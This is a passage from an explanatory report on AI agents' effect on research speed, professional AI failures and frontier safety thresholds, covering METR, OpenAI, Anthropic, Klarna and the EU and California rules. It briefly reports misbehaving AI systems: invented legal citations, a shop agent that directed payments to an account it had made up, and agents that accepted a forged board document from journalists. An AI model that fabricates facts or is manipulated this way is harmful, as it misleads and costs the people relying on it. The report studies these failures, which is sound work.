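Human intervention has a similar effect. METR's agents work alone, but a researcher at OpenAI can interrupt an agent at any time. If she corrects it after ten minutes to save an hour, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, even though the agent might have recovered on its own.

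The gap is probably real, since METR itself finds that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. But it could be anywhere from a few-fold to several dozen-fold, depending on how many tasks were impossible and whose working time the estimates describe.

### How agents that often fail can save time

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time if people can quickly tell which results are good. Suppose a task would take a researcher *T* hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time is

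*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

Delegating therefore saves time whenever *c* is less than *pT*. For a three-hour task, that limit was 41 minutes in March, when the success rate was 23%, and 83 minutes in October, when it was 46%. At the October rate, a researcher who spends half an hour on briefing and checking would need about 2 hours 7 minutes on average, a saving of 29%.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, but researchers often correct an agent and let it continue. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before its September report. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they must have completed more than 26% with or without help. The rate of success without help therefore understates how much AI can help a researcher, though it is a good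 measure of how far AI can replace one.

Researchers can also run several agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at their daily peak. In October, each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. A researcher who works on something else while an agent runs all afternoon loses little time, so her own attention becomes the main limit.

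OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this goal and still have a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the goal requires it to do only some such work with a person directing it and sets no success rate for working alone.

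The savings disappear if people miss the failures. If a researcher at Epoch had accepted Astra's pilot experiment, she might have spent weeks following up a result that came from a badly chosen setting. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgment.

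#### Whether research has become faster

OpenAI's researchers think agents are valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

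OpenAI also has records that do not depend on people's impressions. Its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions. These changes suggest that agents are solving problems that used to take up colleagues' time, but they do not show how good the agents' answers are.

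The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August 2026 it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing capacity grew significantly over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. No group of researchers worked without agents for comparison. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that more hours of agent work produce a matching increase in scientific output.

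OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that agents cannot do takes up a growing share of researchers' time. If agents halve the time needed for tasks that make up 60% of a project's duration and don't speed up the rest, the project takes 70% as long as before. Even if the agents did their part instantly, it would still take 40% as long.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that some components were becoming automated but that people were still involved.

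The work left to people may shrink, however. OpenAI's interviewees said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

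## What happened when firms and professionals relied on AI

Epoch's staff knew they were checking an AI's work. In ordinary use, an opposing lawyer or a customer may be the one to find a mistake, and sometimes nobody finds it. Law firms, a payments company, an office shop and a large medical group have given real work to AI, with very different results.

### Court filings with invented citations

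Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, but a language model can write a correctly formatted citation to a decision that does not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025, describes an early example, *Mata v. Avianca*. Two lawyers suing an airline had used ChatGPT for their research, and at least six of the decisions they cited were invented. When the court asked about these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

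Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The decline may turn out smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older rulings. His total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but only about 700 rulings appear to date from that period, judging by his quarterly counts. Rulings also come after the filings they concern, so the figures for late 2026 partly reflect filings from earlier in the year.

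On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate accused of fraud and human trafficking. The liquidators were trying to find and secure the company's assets. Someone had used AI in preparing the motion.

ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports around three dozen errors in a motion filed by Sullivan & Cromwell. Some were passages attributed to real decisions that did not contain them. One citation had the right case name but the wrong volume, page and year. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), and attached three pages of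 corrections.

The firm already had rules against this. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI, and the training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion broke those rules, and the firm's separate citation review then missed the false citations AI had produced, so they reached the court. The review also missed human errors in another document in the same case, which gave the wrong titles for two reports on forced labour in scam compounds. The firm does not blame AI for those errors.

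Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion, rechecked its other filings and began considering changes to its training and review. Despite the errors, the judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States on 22 April, and in June he said he would recognise the foreign insolvency proceedings, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove*.

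Firms this large rarely appear in the database. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers. About 90% of the firms had between one and 25 lawyers. This does not show that lawyers at small firms are more careless, since nobody knows how many filings those firms prepare with AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing.

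People without lawyers accounted for another 160 US cases, more than the lawyers did. *The New Pro Se* (2026) searched for signs of AI writing in federal civil complaints that people had drafted themselves without a standard form. It estimates that 13.9% of those filed since AI tools became available were written with AI, after allowing for false alarms. These complaints cited more law than others but did not win more often, and courts were more likely to dismiss them. AI may have made the complaints worse, or it may have helped people with weak claims file complaints they could not otherwise have written.

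False citations keep appearing partly because newer models have not always produced fewer of them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, with 6.57% of its citations false in some way. The models wrote about ten citations per document, so at GPT-5.1's rate roughly half of documents would contain at least one false citation if errors were independent. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the results do not cover paid legal tools.

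Yet invented cases are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a search of the records shows whether a case exists. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases and the web check the excerpts. It caught every non-existent case and 84.0% of misrepresented real cases, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

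A tool that finds every invented case would still miss bad arguments. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) warns that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that hurt the client without drawing notice. A judge who reads a weak but correctly cited argument has no reason to ask whether AI wrote it, so these mistakes would never enter Charlotin's database.

### Klarna's customer service

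In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, began using an AI assistant running on OpenAI's models to respond first to customers. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that they settled their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

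Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023, before the assistant's launch. Fortune (2024) reported in December that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results to show that AI could eventually replace every job. The workforce had shrunk through attrition from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, and he hoped to reach 2,000.

In 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* presents this as an admission that customers often still want to talk to a person. Many headlines called the whole AI project a failure, which Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, disputed. He said Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

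The company's figures support him on that point. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, as GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports. Klarna kept AI on the routine questions and added people for the difficult ones, after a first rollout that CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* describes as leaning too far towards cutting costs.

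All these numbers come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the first claims. "The work of 853 agents" depends on how long a person would have spent on each conversation, and some conversations might not have needed a person at all. Siemiatkowski has said that Klarna's automated phone menus and FAQ pages were not especially good before it adopted AI. A company with better help pages would have fewer easy conversations for an assistant to take over, so it should expect smaller savings.

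Averages can also hide the problem that Klarna had to fix. Suppose 90 of every 100 customers ask something simple and get an answer in two minutes, while the other 10 have a disputed payment that the assistant cannot resolve. Average speed and satisfaction could both look excellent even though the 10 customers with the most at stake get no help.

### Anthropic's shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment, called Project Vend and run with Andon Labs, was a real-world counterpart to Vending-Bench. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

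Anthropic (2025) concluded in *Project Vend* that it would not hire Claudius, the AI agent it had running a small shop. The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, it announced an end to staff discounts but resumed them within days.

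The mistakes were easy to notice because the customers worked for the company that had built the model, and many of them enjoyed testing it. The shop was a harsher test than most because few shops have customers who try to talk the manager into bad deals for fun, but it was also gentler because nobody's livelihood depended on the result.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave it better search tools, a customer-tracking system, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive and a third to design merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

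The AI chief executive contributed little to this. It approved requests for lenient treatment, such as refunds, about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising customers anything. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same period, so nobody can say how much each one helped.

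The newer agents still lacked judgment about unfamiliar requests. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

A version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse. The newspaper reported in December 2025 that its journalists had persuaded the agent to give away stock, including a PlayStation 5, and had left it more than $1,000 in debt. When an AI chief executive tried to restore order, the journalists presented a forged document from the company's board, and the agents accepted it. A shop that makes a modest profit when most customers cooperate can still be easy to exploit for customers who are determined to do so. All of these models are at least a year old,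 and no comparable results exist for the leading models of late 2026.

### Doctors' notes at a large medical group

The Permanente Medical Group, in northern California, gave AI a much narrower task in October 2023. With the patient's consent, a program known as an AI scribe listens to the appointment through the doctor's phone and drafts the medical note. The doctor corrects the draft before it enters the patient's record.

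*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) reports that 7,260 of the group's doctors used the scribe in more than 2.5 million appointments over about 14 months. They saved an estimated 15,791 hours of paperwork compared with doctors who did not use it. In a survey, 82% said it had made their work more satisfying.

The saving is only about 22 seconds per appointment, or a little over seven minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Doctors also chose whether to use the scribe, so the comparison may reflect differences between doctors who used it and those who didn't. Lukac and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two AI scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about a tenth compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.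 Doctors in the trial found occasional errors that mattered for a patient's care.

Drafting notes of medical visits suits AI for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge. Everything the note needs was said in the room minutes earlier, so an AI scribe is missing less context than a lawyer's AI. The doctor who checks the note was there and still remembers the conversation. Each note is also short and separate from the next, which limits how far a mistake can spread before someone sees it. But doctors have to keep reading the drafts carefully, and that may become harder as errors get rarer.

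### What case reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often AI fails at work, since routine successes seldom make the news. Charlotin doubts that invented citations are a major problem, given how few cases he has found. The 2,334 rulings worldwide since 2023 are few compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts alone in 2025. But those rulings cover only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

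Reports of success are biased too. Klarna, Anthropic and the Permanente Medical Group all published their own results, and a company whose AI project quietly disappointed has little reason to report it.

It is also often unclear whether a case applies to current AI. The tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 US cases that Pfefferkorn studied, and *Mata v. Avianca* involved a ChatGPT model from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In many cases, a user skipped a check that would have taken minutes. Such cases can help people decide how to supervise AI at work, but they are weak evidence of what a model could do under careful supervision.

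### Surveys of use and profit

Surveys of how many firms and workers use AI provide some of the missing data needed to estimate how often relying on it goes wrong. US Census Bureau figures, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it every day.

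The two surveys are compatible because the Census Bureau counts firms, giving a bakery with five staff the same weight as a bank with fifty thousand, while Gallup counts people, many of whom work for large employers. Some employees also use AI that their firm has not bought. AI use is much higher in law than either average. Hicks cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (students working there for a few months) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

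Companies have so far seen limited financial returns from using AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit (revenue minus running costs). That share had not grown since the previous survey, although models had improved greatly.

This measure could miss considerable progress, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 10% would count the same in both years. It also relies on managers to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. National statistics, which do not depend on managers' impressions, have so far shown a similar pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no break in US productivity growth as of May 2026.

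#### Why returns may be low

Flat profits could mean that AI is too weak for the work, but a capable AI could also leave profits flat, because saving time does not by itself save money. In a firm of 1,000 people, if 16% use AI daily and each saves two hours in a 40-hour week, the firm frees 320 hours, or 0.8% of its working time, spread across 160 people. Unless the firm sells more or employs fewer people, its profit falls by the cost of the AI subscriptions.

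Firms have to reorganise to turn scattered hours of saved time into profit, and that takes years. When developers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied wrote more code with AI, reviews became the bottleneck and the firms did not finish significantly more work. To benefit much from the extra code, the firms would have had to change how they review code, and perhaps how many reviewers they employ.

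Liability is another reason people still check AI's work. Sullivan & Cromwell requires its lawyers to independently verify every answer and citation from AI, and the Prince case gives other firms a reason to do the same. The rule would make sense even if AI got only one citation in a thousand wrong, because the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it in court. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the time AI saves.

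Firms also have to pay for the AI and for connecting it to their records. Competition can hide a real gain, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount and lowers its prices to match, customers benefit but profits do not change.

These explanations are hard to tell apart in a survey. McKinsey's 37% did not rise as models improved, which suggests that ability is not the only obstacle. But firms may still be using older models, or using new ones for the same small tasks. A more reliable AI would also need less checking, so the need for checking partly reflects ability. A better test would compare firms that reorganised their work with firms that did not, all using the same AI for the same task.

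### The claim that 95% of company pilots failed

A much bleaker figure has circulated since August 2025, when news outlets reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found no return from 95% of companies' AI pilots. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), from MIT's NANDA project. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

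The researchers reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. The 95% figure therefore covers every organisation without that benefit, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did run one, a quarter succeeded.

| Stage reached with task-specific AI tools | Share of all organisations | Share of those that ran a pilot |
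|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 60% | n/a |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 100% |
| Successful use | 5% | 25% |

Even the 5% is very uncertain. If it came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it would represent about three of them. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and this sample was not random. The researchers describe their figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews rather than companies' accounts. An interviewee who had not measured a profit could easily be counted as having made none.

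Other results in the same report are difficult to reconcile with its headline finding. About two thirds of projects with an outside supplier reached successful use, compared with about one third of those that companies built themselves. Around 40% of organisations put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use, a far higher share than for specialised tools. NANDA also had an interest in the report's diagnosis, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents. It attributes the failures to tools that do not remember or learn, and recommends agents that do.

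The figure also leaves out AI that employees used on their own. Only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% of the companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. Any time those workers saved would not have shown up in the results of a pilot.

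## How safety policies decide that a model has crossed a threshold

AI developers have to judge a model's abilities earlier than the firms that use it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer needs to know before releasing it. Many leading developers therefore set capability thresholds. They describe a dangerous ability in advance, check new models for it, and add safeguards if a model has or might have it.

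*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Most of the safeguards in these policies either make it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers from training that a thief would need to run a copy) or limit what users can get from the model, for instance by blocking answers about making a virus more contagious.

Tests often don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a policy also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and committed to making a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under such a rule, a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous must treat it as dangerous.

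### The thresholds of three companies

The table simplifies the main thresholds for three kinds of danger. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, though Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind's follow its wording of September 2025.

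| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Meaningfully helps novices make a known biological threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses by itself | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
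| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could do all the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost |

Anthropic has a second biological threshold, for models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. OpenAI has a "Critical" level above High in all three areas. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added a further set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas and merged its treatment of AI research and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

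The kind of evidence used depends more on the danger being assessed than on the company. For biology, all three companies have used knowledge tests, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures, and the judgment of experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic has also run uplift trials, and OpenAI lists laboratory studies among the deeper checks it may carry out.

To assess cyberattack ability, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on agent tasks. The agent gets access to a program or network with a hidden weakness and has to break in, and a computer can check whether it succeeded. Experts also help judge borderline cases. In 2026, OpenAI used both test results and expert assessments to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

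To decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the companies first used agent tasks, such as making a training program run faster. They now also use records of what their own staff do with AI.

Whatever evidence a company uses, a few people inside it decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they share that decision with the board and with a trust that oversees the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the leadership. Google DeepMind (2025) describes tests that give early warning, followed by a broader assessment of the model. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little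 outside accountability.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High ability, and during development as well for a model with Critical ability. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, and High ability in AI research called only for stronger security.

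Anthropic used to promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. For biology, Anthropic still commits to protections at least as strong as its current ones. For automated AI research, it plans ambitious security projects and full logs of important development work, but it does not guarantee that a model capable of such research would be safe.

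### The rules in California and the European Union

Two sets of rules now require developers to have policies of this kind. Both begin with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses 10^26. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290.

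Policies use compute as a proxy for ability because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute limit. A model trained with more compute is usually more capable, but better training methods let later models reach the same ability with less. Passing the European limit therefore creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous. A developer can argue that its model is not, and the Commission can classify a model below the limit as dangerous.

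Above these limits, both sets of rules consider a model's abilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define tiers for these risks, usually by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must test models with up-to-date methods, which can include question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies, and make a serious effort to draw out each model's abilities. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

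California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, including how they set thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them. The thresholds must address "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework.

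Neither set of rules specifies how much help with a virus is too much. The law sets the compute threshold, and developers choose the capability threshold and the test for it. SB 53 does, however, make it riskier for developers to ignore a threshold they have published. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with laws like SB 53, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

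### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the company's biological threshold was almost the same as the one in the table. Anthropic had been able to show that every earlier model fell clearly short of it.

According to the Opus 4 system card, the safety document its developer published with the model, Opus 4 improved on its predecessors in tool use and in knowledge of some areas of biology, but performed unevenly on questions about biological weapons.

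Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only score. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards for the trial. The margins of error were wide, at 11 to 13 points for each group, but the difference between the internet-only group and the Opus 4 group is too large to be due to chance.

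Graders in the trial scored a written plan, so the trial did not show that anyone could have made the weapon. Someone without laboratory experience could have a good plan and still fail to carry it out, just as someone could pass a bar exam and still fail at legal work.

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. Sonnet 4, released on the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

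The stronger safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid people to look for ways around the classifiers. To protect the weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that staff would have time to notice someone stealing a model.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that these safeguards had to meet. According to the policy's changelog, version 2.2, dated 14 May, no longer required protection against employees who used sophisticated methods or worked for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. That is a fair argument about biology, but the company still relaxed the requirement just before it first had to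 meet it.

### From question tests to records of work

Knowledge tests could rule out a biological danger only while models failed them. Now that models pass, the tests cannot show whether the danger exists. Developers cannot use records of real work instead, because they cannot observe people making biological weapons. They have to rely on trials like the one with Opus 4, harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, and experts.

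AI research is different because developers can watch it every day in their own offices. According to Anthropic's changelog, the first version of its policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that would only prompt further testing, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, it split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

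By late 2025 Anthropic's models were scoring close to the maximum on its tests of AI research, so the tests could provide little evidence that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic also surveyed heavy users of Claude, whose median estimate was that it made them about twice as productive. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report consisted largely of internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and another staff survey. Most of this evidence was not public.

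METR (2026) concluded in May that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case. It thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people are bad at this kind of estimate. METR further objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

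Work records also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But more code does not necessarily mean faster research. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, more code did not mean significantly more finished work. OpenAI's records of delegated tasks come closer to measuring results, though staff choose which tasks to include.

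Anthropic's current policy tries to measure the outcome itself, which is how fast its models are improving.

### What doubling the pace of progress means

Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double. For the doubling to count, the new pace must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

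In Anthropic's example, a developer triples its training compute in a normal year and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these improve its models as much as a ninefold increase in compute would. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in compute (9 × 9).

This takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). To estimate the extra research labour needed, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace with the same compute would then require nine times the labour.

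Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. The agreement between these figures is limited support, because Cotra considers hers very uncertain and the staff were judging their own speed.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI kept progress steady only by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the growth of compute. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing rate. It acknowledges that this has been hard to turn into a workable test.

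### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside estimate so far of how fast an AI developer is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

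METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores for Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on which models METR counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. From public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned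 to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might.

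Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

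Anthropic and METR both had reasons to want particular results. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

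Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence behind Anthropic's index comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal success rates differ because of the same problem. Models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the index's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

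### Anthropic's declaration

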